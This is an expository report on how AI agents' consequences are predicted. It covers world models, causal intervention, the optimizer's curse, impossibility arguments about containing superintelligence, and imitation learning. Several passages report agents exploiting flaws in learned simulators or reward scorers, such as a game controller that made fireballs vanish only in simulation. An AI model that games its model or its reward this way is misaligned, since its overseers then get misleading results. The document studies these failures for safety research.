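# Predicting the consequences of an AI agent's actions

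## What it means to predict the consequences of an action

Predicting the consequences of an action means estimating, before anyone carries it out, how the world will differ afterwards. This is an old goal in artificial intelligence. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) lists "What will happen if I do a certain action?" among the questions that an intelligent machine should answer from its model of the world. The goal has since become practical, because AI systems now act. An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment, usually over many steps. It might edit files, send messages or move a robot arm. A claim that an agent is safe is partly a prediction of what its actions will cause.

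### Agents, policies and world models

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn to act from rewards. Time advances in steps. The *state* is the condition of the environment at one step, and an *action* is what the agent does there. The *policy* is the rule, learned or written, by which the agent picks an action in each situation. The *horizon* is the number of steps that a prediction or plan covers. A transition rule connects each step with the next:

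P(next state | state, action)

Predicting the consequences of an action means estimating the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adds a term for the particular environment, since the same movement has different results in different kitchens. Agents rarely see the whole state, so Zhu's policy takes as input the task and everything the agent has observed and done so far.

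A *world model* is anything that predicts how an environment will change, given its present state and an action. Zhu complains that researchers use the term loosely, for everything from physics-like simulators to systems that generate future observations and actions together. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, distinguishes explicit world models from implicit ones. An explicit world model is a separate object that people or programs can query, while an implicit one is predictive knowledge inside a trained system that has no separate part for it. Explicit models make it much easier to check a prediction before the agent acts.

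An invented example helps here. A company tells an agent to free space on a full disk, and the agent proposes deleting a backup folder. Suppose that 5% of such folders hold the only copy of their contents. Deleting one of those loses data, and deleting any other loses nothing, so a correct world model gives an unchecked deletion a 5% chance of data loss. (Whether the loss counts as harm is a separate question.)

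Now let the agent plan two steps: search for a second copy, then delete the folder if the search finds one. Predicting the result takes a *rollout*, a chain of predictions in which each predicted state is the input to the next. Oh keeps the word for imagined sequences and calls a real one a trajectory. With s for states and a for actions, the two-step rule is

P(s₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σ P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁)

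where the sum runs over every possible middle state s₁. Suppose the search always finds a copy that exists, but where none exists it mistakes an out-of-date copy for a good one 2% of the time. The middle step then has three possible states:

- a copy exists and the search finds it (95%);
- no copy exists and the search comes back empty (4.9%);
- no copy exists and the search reports one anyway (0.1%).

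The agent then deletes the data in every case where the search reported a copy, but the data is lost only if that report was false. The plan has a 0.1% risk of data loss. Longer rollouts work the same way, though an early error carries into every later step.

### Three questions about one agent

Someone who asks whether the clean-up agent is dangerous could be asking whether it will delete the folder, whether deleting the folder would lose data, or how often the company will lose data with the agent running on its machines. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives each question its own model. An agent model predicts actions from observations, an environment model predicts observations from actions, and a joint model predicts the stream of actions and observations that the agent and environment produce when they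 interact.

The joint rate alone doesn't show how often an agent deletes something or how risky each deletion is. Suppose the agent makes an unchecked deletion in one of every 200 clean-ups, with a 5% risk of data loss each time. The company then loses data in 0.025% of clean-ups. Another agent might delete a backup folder in a quarter of all clean-ups but search first, so that only 0.1% of its deletions lose data. Its joint rate is also 0.025%. If a fuller disk led both agents to delete more often, their joint rates would diverge, because each extra deletion by the first agent is fifty times as likely to lose data.

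Baltieri and colleagues use a machine with one hidden bit to show how much the models can differ. One action replaces the bit with a fresh coin flip, the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading. Because an agent could leave the bit alone and collect readings indefinitely, a model that covers every possible course of action needs infinitely many states, one for each degree of confidence about the bit. The researchers then attach a simple controller that never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, and the coupled system passes through just five distinct predictive states. The five-state model is exact for everything this controller does, but it can't predict what would happen if the bit were left alone a third time in a row.

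They prove more generally that a joint model determines an environment model only for the actions the agent actually takes in each situation. For any other action, their construction returns a failure symbol instead of a prediction.

### Seeing and doing

The same gap appears in the disk example when someone estimates the risk from past records. Suppose the company's administrators have always searched for a second copy before deleting anything. They considered 10,000 backup folders, of which 500 had no other copy. They spared 490 of those, deleted the remaining 9,510 folders, and lost data in 10 cases. About 0.1% of the deletions in the logs therefore led to lost data.

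That figure is an *observational* prediction: what usually follows when someone is seen to take the action. The agent's designers need an *interventional* one, a prediction of what follows if the agent takes the action, whatever led to it. Oh sets the two side by side in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote interventions with a "do":

P(loss | delete) = 0.1%

P(loss | do(delete)) = 5%

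Both numbers are correct. The administrators searched for second copies to decide which folders to delete, so a deletion in their logs is good evidence that a second copy existed. An agent's deletion is not evidence of a second copy if the agent didn't check for one first.

If the company's logs also cover the folders that administrators spared, an analyst can recover the 5% by working out what deletion does to each kind of folder and weighting by how common that kind is, which gives 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 5%. If the logs hold only deletions, more entries would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise. These administrators never deleted a folder without searching first, so Baltieri and colleagues' model would return its failure symbol for that action. An ordinary learned predictor has no such symbol unless someone builds one in, and it may well return 0.1%.

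McCarthy and Hayes noticed early that "do" also raises a philosophical problem. A man asked how he would feel tonight if he had challenged someone to a duel may reply that he cannot imagine the state of mind in which he would do it. They concluded that the result of an action nobody will take exists only relative to some representation of the world. The 5% assumes that only the check is missing, but an agent might skip the search because of a bug, a broken tool or an order to hurry, and each of these could change what else goes wrong.

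### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome is weak evidence for or against a probability, so forecasters need standards that apply across many cases. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give probability p happen in a share p of cases. Good calibration under one policy doesn't guarantee good calibration under another. A forecaster who gives every deletion a 0.1% chance of loss is well calibrated on the administrators' logs, but the same forecasts are too low by a factor of fifty for the agent that skips the search.

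Calibration also gives no credit for knowing more. A forecaster who gives 5% to every unchecked deletion is calibrated, and so is one who inspects each folder and correctly answers 0% or 100%. A scoring rule can tell them apart. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score, a common choice, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened: ln p if data disappears, ln(1 − p) if it does not. A perfect forecast scores zero and every other forecast scores less. If the true chance of loss is q, the expected score is

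q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The derivative of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting q.

For unchecked deletions q is 5%. A forecaster who says 5% has an expected score of −0.199 per case, and one who copies 0.1% from the logs has an expected score of −0.346. But when no data is lost, the second forecaster scores better, −0.001 against −0.051. Over ten unchecked deletions there is a 60% chance that no data is lost (0.95 to the tenth power), in which case the worse forecaster finishes ahead, so it takes a long record to score forecasts of rare losses reliably. The rule also assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. If a forecast of 5% leads someone to stop the deletion, there is no outcome to score it against.

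### From axioms to learned models

McCarthy and Hayes doubted that anyone would ordinarily have the information to assign such numbers, and they worked in logic. Their *situation calculus* treats a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, and result(p, σ, s) as the situation that follows when person p carries out action σ in situation s. A program would use sentences in this language to prove that a plan reaches its goal. McCarthy and Hayes ran into difficulty with a plan to look up a number in the telephone book and dial it. To prove that a conversation would follow, they had to add premises that the caller still has a telephone after looking up the number and that the other person is still at home. They noted that n actions and m changeable properties might require mn such statements. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that would be 100,000 statements, almost all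 of them specifying that an action leaves a property unchanged. This is the *frame problem*. They also had trouble with exceptions, because the page might be missing, the line might be down, and the list of such possibilities had no natural end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the solution as assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this default, because adding a new fact never invalidates an earlier conclusion, so logicians spent years developing systems that could. They have more or less solved the technical problem. The wider problem is how an agent can tell which effects are relevant and when it can stop looking for more. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update the cup's position and can ignore the room's temperature, but if a spoon was resting in the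 cup, it must update the spoon's position too. The disk agent might similarly overlook a nightly job that reads from the backup folder.

Learned world models replace the axioms with a rule fitted to experience. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) paired two neural networks. One, the controller, chose actions. The other learned to predict the next inputs, including signals for "pain" and "pleasure", and the controller used this model to improve its choices. Schmidhuber warned of a deadlock in which the controller repeats one action and the model never learns what the alternatives would do, a gap similar to the one in the administrators' logs. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) chained copies of a learned model, one for each step of a plan, and adjusted the plan to improve the predicted reward.

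Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) extended the idea to raw video in *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 plays of a video game by a random player, trained a model to predict what comes next, and then trained a small controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside that model. In the real game, the controller survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to count as solving it. That success depended on adding randomness to the model's predictions. With almost none, the simulated monsters never fired, and controllers trained there scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in simulation but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. In other runs, the controller learned to move in ways that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which worked only in the simulation. A model can be good enough to learn from and still have faults that an agent will find if exploiting them increases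 its reward.

By 2026, simulations had become far richer. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds in real time, with sound and physics. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to simulate the environments in which software agents work. A disk clean-up agent would need this kind of world model.

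## Why safety is said to depend on prediction, and how far prediction can go

An agent that plans needs some way to compare actions, and the standard one is expected value. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, then adds up the results:

EV(action) = Σ P(outcome | do(action)) × V(outcome)

The agent takes the action with the highest total. If its predictions, P, are wrong, it can do harm even when its values, V, are exactly right. The case for foresight starts from this point, though debates about AI safety often centre on values.

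### Good values with a bad forecast

Suppose the disk clean-up agent has the same values as its owners. Freeing the space is worth 1, losing data costs 100, and leaving the disk alone is worth 0. Deleting the backup folder unchecked, with its 5% risk of data loss, has an expected value of 1 − 5 = −4. Searching for a second copy, and deleting only if the search reports one, has an expected value of 0.851 (a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 0.1% chance of losing 99). An agent with a correct world model therefore searches first. But if the agent has inferred from the administrators' logs that deletions lose data 0.1% of the time, it values an unchecked deletion at 0.9, slightly more than the search, and deletes the folder without searching. This has a 5% chance of destroying the data, even though the agent values the data as highly as its owners do.

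Bellot, Richens and Everitt allow for this gap in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). The agent in their mathematical framework maximises expected utility under its own internal model of the world, and they see no reason in principle to expect that model to match reality.

An agent can correct bad forecasts by trial and error when mistakes are frequent and do little harm. This works badly for rare losses, since an observer needs about 3,000 trials without a single loss to be 95% confident that the risk per trial is below 0.1%. It fails when one loss is final, as when an agent destroys the only copy of a company's records or, at the extreme, causes human extinction. *Taming the fire of intelligence*, an essay by Peter Kuhn, similarly argues that developers can run a chess program to find out what goals it has learned, but cannot do this with a potentially dangerous general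 intelligence.

Testing an agent in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of its environment, avoids some of the danger. Anyone who relies on the test must still predict that the agent's actions will have the same effects in the real environment. An overseer could instead judge whether each action seems acceptable, but an overseer who cares about outcomes must also predict them.

### Choosing the best-looking plan selects for errors

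A forecaster whose errors average zero can still be unsafe for a planning agent to rely on, because the agent acts on the highest forecast, which is likely to be an overestimate.

Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions, all with the same true value, and estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The actions are equally good, so the one it picks is simply the one with the most flattering error. The expected size of the largest of n such errors is

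E[max] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. For n = 100 this comes to about 2.5. The chosen action looks 2.5 better than it is, although none of the 100 forecasts was biased. With 3 actions the figure is 0.85 and with 10,000 it is 3.85, so a more thorough search produces a more exaggerated forecast.

Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. It weakens when the options' true values differ, because the action with the highest forecast is then often the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives simulated figures for three options. When the true values are equal, the expected exaggeration is 0.85. When they are one standard deviation of forecasting error apart, it is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard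 deviations apart, it is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the curse weakens more slowly than first reported.

The exaggeration does no damage when the agent must choose among 100 equally good actions, since any of them would have turned out the same. It can lead to harm when the agent also has the option of doing nothing. If all 100 actions have a true value of −1 and doing nothing is worth 0, the best-looking action still appears to be worth about +1.5, so the agent acts and does harm. It would do so less often if it considered fewer options.

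When all the forecasts are equally reliable, the agent can correct for their errors by moving each estimate towards the average. If true values have variance τ² and errors have variance σ², it should keep only τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each estimate's difference from the average. But this requires knowing σ, and an agent usually has the least evidence about its most unusual options. Suppose that 50 of the 100 equal actions are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and 50 are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 2. An agent that ignores this difference in reliability will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar action, and on average that action will look 4.5 better than it is.

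*SAFER* (2026), which describes a planner for self-driving cars, makes the same observation about learned world models: maximising the predicted score draws the planner towards candidates that the model overestimates, typically ones that the training data do not cover. It also shows that only two errors limit the resulting loss. The chosen plan must have a predicted value at least as high as that of the truly best plan, so

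true(best) − true(chosen) ≤ [true(best) − predicted(best)] + [predicted(chosen) − true(chosen)]

A model can be accurate on average over millions of plans and still fail at those two.

An inaccurate model would be harmless if it kept plans in the right order. If it overrated every plan by the same amount, for instance, the agent would make the same choices as it would with an accurate model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two world models *exploitable* if, with the same rewards in both, one rates policy A above policy B and the other does the reverse. The disk agent's log-based model and the true one are such a pair. The paper proves that when policies can vary freely over time, every inaccurate model puts some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does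 not guarantee that the problem is avoided, although it does for the corresponding problem with wrong rewards. However, the paper derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the agent plans, within which it can avoid a relaxed form of the problem.

These proofs show that a reversal exists somewhere, but not whether a planner would find it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, looked for the effect in a simulated maze, using a fixed, learned world model to plan a robot's movements. The planner began with random action sequences and adjusted them in small steps to bring the predicted endpoint closer to the goal. The researchers could reset the simulator to exactly the same state, so they could carry out each plan and compare the result with the prediction. The first 10 steps cut the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the true error was 23.4, although the predicted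 error had kept falling. Over the search, the gap between true and predicted error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

They then gave the same model plans from different sources. For action sequences recorded in its training data, the average gap was only 1.9, and the model's ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.41 with their real results. For plans produced by the search, the gap was 17.4 and the correlation was −0.03, no better than chance. A test on recorded actions would therefore have overstated how well the model performs when an agent plans with it. But most recorded actions weren't aimed at the goal, and the selected ones had worse results than the search. The best results came from a generator that had learned from the recordings to propose plausible plans for a given goal, with the world model choosing among them. Those plans had a gap of only 1.2.

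The effect varies in strength. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners on a simulated navigation task and found that all of them overestimated their return by about 2 units. But the planner that combined gradient-based optimisation with sampling overestimated no more than the one that used sampling alone. The paper attributes the shared overestimate to how it trained the value estimate, which was deliberately fitted to the upper part of the range of returns.

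Search can select for errors in V in the same way. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners that searched for plans rated highly by scoring functions learned from preferences. Searching harder lowered the true return on all but one task, whereas with a perfect scorer it lowered the return on only one. Ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. One scorer judged about 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, but its ranking of the planner's proposed plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true ranking.

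### Is prediction more fundamental than alignment?

So far this report has discussed the agent's own forecasts. People who want to know whether an agent is safe also have to predict what it will do and what will follow. In an essay for a contest on the future of AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the *prediction problem* and argue that it is more fundamental than the alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems whose values match human ones.

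Some researchers say that all AI safety research tries to build systems whose outcomes fall within a target set, such as all futures in which humanity survives, or only those in which a system never lies to its operators. Knowing that a system is aligned requires knowing what states it will work towards, which is already a prediction about what it will do. Solving the alignment problem therefore requires solving the prediction problem.

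The argument is about knowledge. A system could have excellent values by luck, even if nobody could predict anything about it. *Unpredictability and the increasing difficulty of AI*, an essay that develops the same line of thought, excludes alignment by chance from its definition of a solution. With that definition, the argument is hard to resist, but it is also more modest than it first appears. It claims only that nobody can vouch for a system without grounds for expecting it to behave well.

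Many people would answer that an agent's goals can give us grounds to trust it. Someone playing against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can't predict its next move. If they could, they would play as well as it does. But they know it is trying to win, and can confidently expect it to beat them. If an AI system's goals match ours, perhaps we can trust the results without predicting its actions.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody needs to predict every move. What people need to predict is whether the system's behaviour tends to lead into the target set, and they argue that an appeal to goals cannot supply this. Their reply depends on what a utility function, the formal version of a goal, is supposed to be:

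- **A summary of behaviour.** On this view, rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Nobody can then know a system's utility function without already knowing how it behaves, so the appeal to goals is circular.
- **Something the system learned in training.** Developers train a robot to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to find the square, or it may have learned to like red, in which case it might start painting the floor once it has access to paint. To find out which, they seem to need a prediction of what it will do.
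- **Something engineers wrote into the system.** Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing a hard-wired utility function would solve the prediction problem. But they regard such functions as a technological fantasy, because developers train the most promising systems to reduce an error on training data, and that error function says little about what the system will do elsewhere.

The circularity charge holds for the behavioural view. The case against learned goals is weaker, because researchers might find a goal by examining the system's internals without first predicting its behaviour. *Unpredictability and the increasing difficulty of AI* includes this among its routes to alignment, but counts finding the goal as a prediction about part of the agent. This protects the thesis by broadening "prediction" to cover almost any knowledge of the system.

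The concession about hard-wired goals seems too generous. The disk agent had the right utility function and destroyed data anyway, because its world model was wrong. AlphaGo's case is easier because the rules of Go specify what every move does to the board, and a long record of games shows how well the program plays. A spectator who expects it to win relies on that competence as much as on its goal. Most environments lack such rules, so for most agents a known goal supports a prediction only when there is also evidence that the agent's forecasts are good.

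The same essay also argues that a less intelligent agent can't predict a more intelligent one, because more intelligence requires a better model of the environment and the weaker agent would need to capture a model better than its own. This is a reasonable argument about predicting individual actions, but it doesn't extend to every feature of the result. The Go spectator, though a weak player, can predict the winner with near certainty, and that may be all the spectator needs to know.

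### What the halting problem rules out

Some researchers think mathematics settles the matter against prediction. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the *halting problem*. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use it to argue that no algorithm can reliably tell whether a superintelligent machine will harm people. Their proof has four steps:

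1. Suppose there were a program Harm(R, D) that always reported correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Write another program, HaltHarm(T, I), which runs any program T on input I in isolation and, if T stops, carries out a harmful action.
3. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops, for any T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

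Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to simulate any program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can guarantee its containment, and that at best a checker will have a small but positive error rate.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that engineers build reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether any given program will behave like a calculator on every input.

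This reply needs refining, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program. It is unpredictable because its harmful action depends on the result of an arbitrary computation. The proof therefore doesn't apply to systems in which harm does not depend on arbitrary computations. CSER suggests building AI systems that never run arbitrary subroutines. A weaker restriction can also be enough, such as letting the disk agent run arbitrary code only in a sandbox with no access to the backup folder. Nobody can say in general whether that code will stop, but it won't delete the folder.

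Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proof still shifts the burden of proof to developers who want to guarantee safety. They note that language models with external memory can in principle carry out any computation, so these developers have to show that their systems do not use this ability in the dangerous way. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted systems would be much use for problems such as epidemics or climate change. The proof does not support this objection, which is about what a useful system must be able to do.

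In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose a way to stay within the class of systems that escapes undecidability. They would build systems from components with proven properties, combine them using operations that preserve those properties, and require the whole system to always halt. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers meets this last requirement. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs, but for L = 300 that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because checking every input is impractical, they suggest running a judge program on each output and substituting a harmless default if the judge rejects it. For an agent, this moves the difficulty to the judge, which has to predict what each output will lead to.

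*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is a recent version of the impossibility argument. It relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. As with Turing's result, no single method can be right about all programs, but safety proofs for particular programs remain possible.

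Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes more exactly what is impossible for a gatekeeper that reads a program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden operation. If a program will break the rule, running it long enough will prove it. But no method can eventually certify every program that keeps the rule, because however long a program has run without a violation, its next step might be the forbidden one. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers greater than 2 in turn and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying that this program is safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture.

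A time limit makes the question decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until the limit. No checker that is always right can be much faster, because a program could run the faster checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million short random programs, 1.6% broke the rule, and a 128-step test caught every violation. An 8-step test missed 30% of the violations among the longest programs.

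The halting argument matters most when a capable agent writes code to get past a particular checker. The checker can still guard against this by accepting only programs from a class it can check and rejecting the rest, including many harmless ones. The verifier for Linux kernel extensions already works this way.

Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation in these theorems is a specified event, not a model of harm. For the disk agent, this limitation matters more than any from computability theory. Reading the agent's code might show that it will delete the folder, but no analysis of the code can show whether another copy exists. Any proof about an action's consequences therefore depends on a model of the world.

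### Can an agent foresee its own decision?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want a stronger conclusion than the halting problem supports. They argue that even a specialised predictor, made for one highly intelligent system, is impossible. Their *self-prediction argument* has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety predictor existed for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could use it to predict with certainty those of its deliberations that make unsafe outcomes more or less likely.

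The idea is that deliberating means weighing reasons, and that there is no shortcut to the answer. A simple and reliable predictor would be a shortcut, so it follows that no such predictor exists.

They defend the first premise as an intuition rather than deriving it. They say it is compatible with determinism, because someone who knew the complete state of a person's brain might predict what that person will choose for dinner, but the calculation would take more work than making the choice. They also consider whether the premise merely reflects human psychology. They think it follows from what it is to be moved by reasons, but admit this is hard to establish.

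The second premise depends on three claims, each of which can be questioned: that a safety predictor would reveal the results of the relevant deliberations, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that a safety predictor must be simpler than the system it makes predictions about.

A predictor might establish that an outcome is safe without revealing any decision. If a lock prevents the disk agent from deleting the last copy of a file, the agent can be certain that it will not delete that copy, whatever it decides about the folder. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum restrict their claim to deliberations that change the chance of an unsafe outcome, so their argument does not apply to a system whose surroundings or design make its deliberation irrelevant to that outcome.

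Designers might also deny an agent access to the predictor, or to its own source code, which the predictor needs as input. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc and doubt that anyone could build a flexible learner that cannot learn one particular thing.

As for simplicity, they fear that a predictor more complex than the agent might itself be intelligent and would then need its own predictor. But Pérez-Acle's results show that a checker that is always right about every program using up to m bits of memory must itself use more than about m bits. An agent the size of those programs therefore could not simply run such a checker on itself. The result does not apply to a predictor for one particular agent, which might be small.

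The argument's largest gap is that it only rules out predicting decisions with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of knowing that one won't have ice cream for dinner. They accept that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, but respond that, with so much at stake, such predictions would need provable error margins, which nobody can currently supply for general AI systems. They also appeal to Conant and Ashby's *good regulator theorem*, which they take to show that anything controlling a system must share its structure, so a controller for a dangerous AI would be just as complex and dangerous. This seems to ask too much of a controller, since a thermostat can keep a room warm by measuring only its temperature.

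The argument that remains applies only to proofs of safety for unconstrained deliberating agents, and it persuades only readers who share the intuition behind its first premise. Kuhn's later essay calls it intuition-based and inessential to the main point. A commenter on the essay added that most alignment researchers had given up on certainty long ago.

### What past behaviour reveals about new settings

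If certainty is impossible, the natural alternative is to extrapolate from an agent's observed behaviour. Bellot and colleagues work out exactly how much an observer can predict this way, under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under its internal model, and that observers can see that utility and the results of every decision. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where observers have watched it.

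Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B (0 and 1 in their paper). In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, called "high" here for simplicity. Under treatment A, 20% of all patients have high pressure and a good outcome, and 20% have high pressure and a bad one. Under treatment B, every patient with high pressure has a good outcome. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the high value. Which treatment will the AI choose for these patients?

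We can't tell from the data, which show how the 40% respond when their pressure is high but not how the other 60% would respond if a drug raised it. Depending on how those 60% respond, the share of good outcomes could be anywhere from 40% to 100% under treatment B and from 20% to 80% under treatment A. Bellot and colleagues give two complete causal models that agree on everything observed so far. With the new drug, one model predicts a success rate of 80% for B and 20% for A, while the other predicts 40% for B and 80% for A. An AI with either model would have behaved the same way up to this point.

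They call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new setting if observers can rule out at least one decision, whichever of the possible models the agent has. It is *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. Suppose that the new setting fixes some variable Z at a value z, that utility Y lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent sees no further information about the individual case. Observers can then rule out a decision d* if and only if some alternative d satisfies

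E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z] P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here P_d(z) is how often Z took the value z in the original environment under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the worst that d could do in the new setting, assuming zero utility in every case not yet observed. The right side is the best that d* could do, assuming full utility in every such case. In the medical example, comparing B with A gives 0.4 against 0.8, and the reverse comparison gives 0.2 against 1, so observers can't rule out either treatment. (The full theorem adjusts both sides for whatever context the agent does see.)

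Whether the condition holds depends heavily on how familiar the new setting is. If 90% of the original patients had high blood pressure, and treatment B helped all of them while treatment A helped half, B's worst case would be 0.9 and A's best case 0.55. Observers could then be sure that the AI would not choose A. If the value z has never occurred before, the left side of the condition is 0 and the right side is 1, and no amount of data about other values helps.

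Prediction is even harder if the agent learns that something has changed but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the agent did before. Observers can narrow the possibilities by watching the agent in several environments or by knowing part of the causal structure behind its decisions.

Relaxing the favourable assumptions widens the bounds again. In the medical example, the advantage that the AI sees in treatment B over A could be as low as −0.4. If its model of the original environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, this lower bound falls to −0.55. An AI might also have learned to pursue a proxy that tends to accompany the intended utility. If a good outcome on the real measure implies a good one on the proxy at least 90% of the time, the bound is −0.64. If observers know nothing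 about the relation between the two, the bound is −1, the lowest possible value, and they cannot use the AI's past behaviour to predict what it will choose. Bellot and colleagues take their results as support for designing or inferring agents' world models to make AI systems predictable.

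## Judging actions by imitation, by approval or by outcome

An agent's past behaviour is a weak guide to how it will act in new settings, but developers also shape its behaviour through training, which needs a signal that scores some actions above others. The signal can come from what a person did in the same situation, what a person prefers, or what the action causes. Only the third is based directly on consequences. But people who demonstrate or rate actions usually have consequences in mind, so the agent indirectly learns some of what they know about the world.

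### Copying the administrators

An imitating agent learns to make the human's recorded actions as probable as possible. Training maximises

Σ log π(human's action | situation)

where π is the agent's policy and the sum runs over the recorded cases. Nothing in the formula depends on what happened after the action.

Suppose the company trains its disk agent to imitate its administrators, who deleted 9,510 of 10,000 backup folders and lost data in only 10 cases because they searched for a second copy first. The training records give each folder's name and size and the administrators' decision, but leave out that search. If a folder's name and size are unrelated to whether it has a second copy, the policy that best fits the records deletes each folder with a probability of 95.1%. On the next 10,000 folders, the agent will delete about as many as the administrators did, but it will choose them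 at random, so it will delete about 476 of the 500 folders that have no other copy.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) models this gap by dividing hidden information into what the expert can see, which poor record-keeping may have left out, and what the expert cannot see either. Better records help if they include the search, because the agent can then copy that too. But some extra information makes imitation worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well but drives badly. The paper also cites an experiment in a realistic driving simulator, where giving an imitator the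 car's recent path improved its predictions of held-out human driving but raised its average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. De Haan and colleagues argue that an imitator should learn P(action | do(situation)), what the expert would do if someone put them in that situation, so that it doesn't use the effects of the expert's decision to predict that decision.

An imitator can sometimes succeed without seeing everything the expert saw. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots to cross mazes by copying an expert that could see its own orientation. The imitators instead had a compass that the wind disturbed. Those trained with ordinary methods relied on the compass and almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. Methods that used a causal diagram to work out which inputs to ignore averaged 90% of the expert's success rate,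 because the robots could still navigate using positions and joint angles. The disk agent has no such substitute, so it has to search for a second copy to find out whether one exists.

### Rating the agent's plans

Developers can also ask people to compare. A rater sees two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same request x and picks one. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard statistical model of such choices, gives each response a numerical reward r and assumes that

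P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Developers adjust a reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. They then train the agent to produce responses with a high r, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The whole method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

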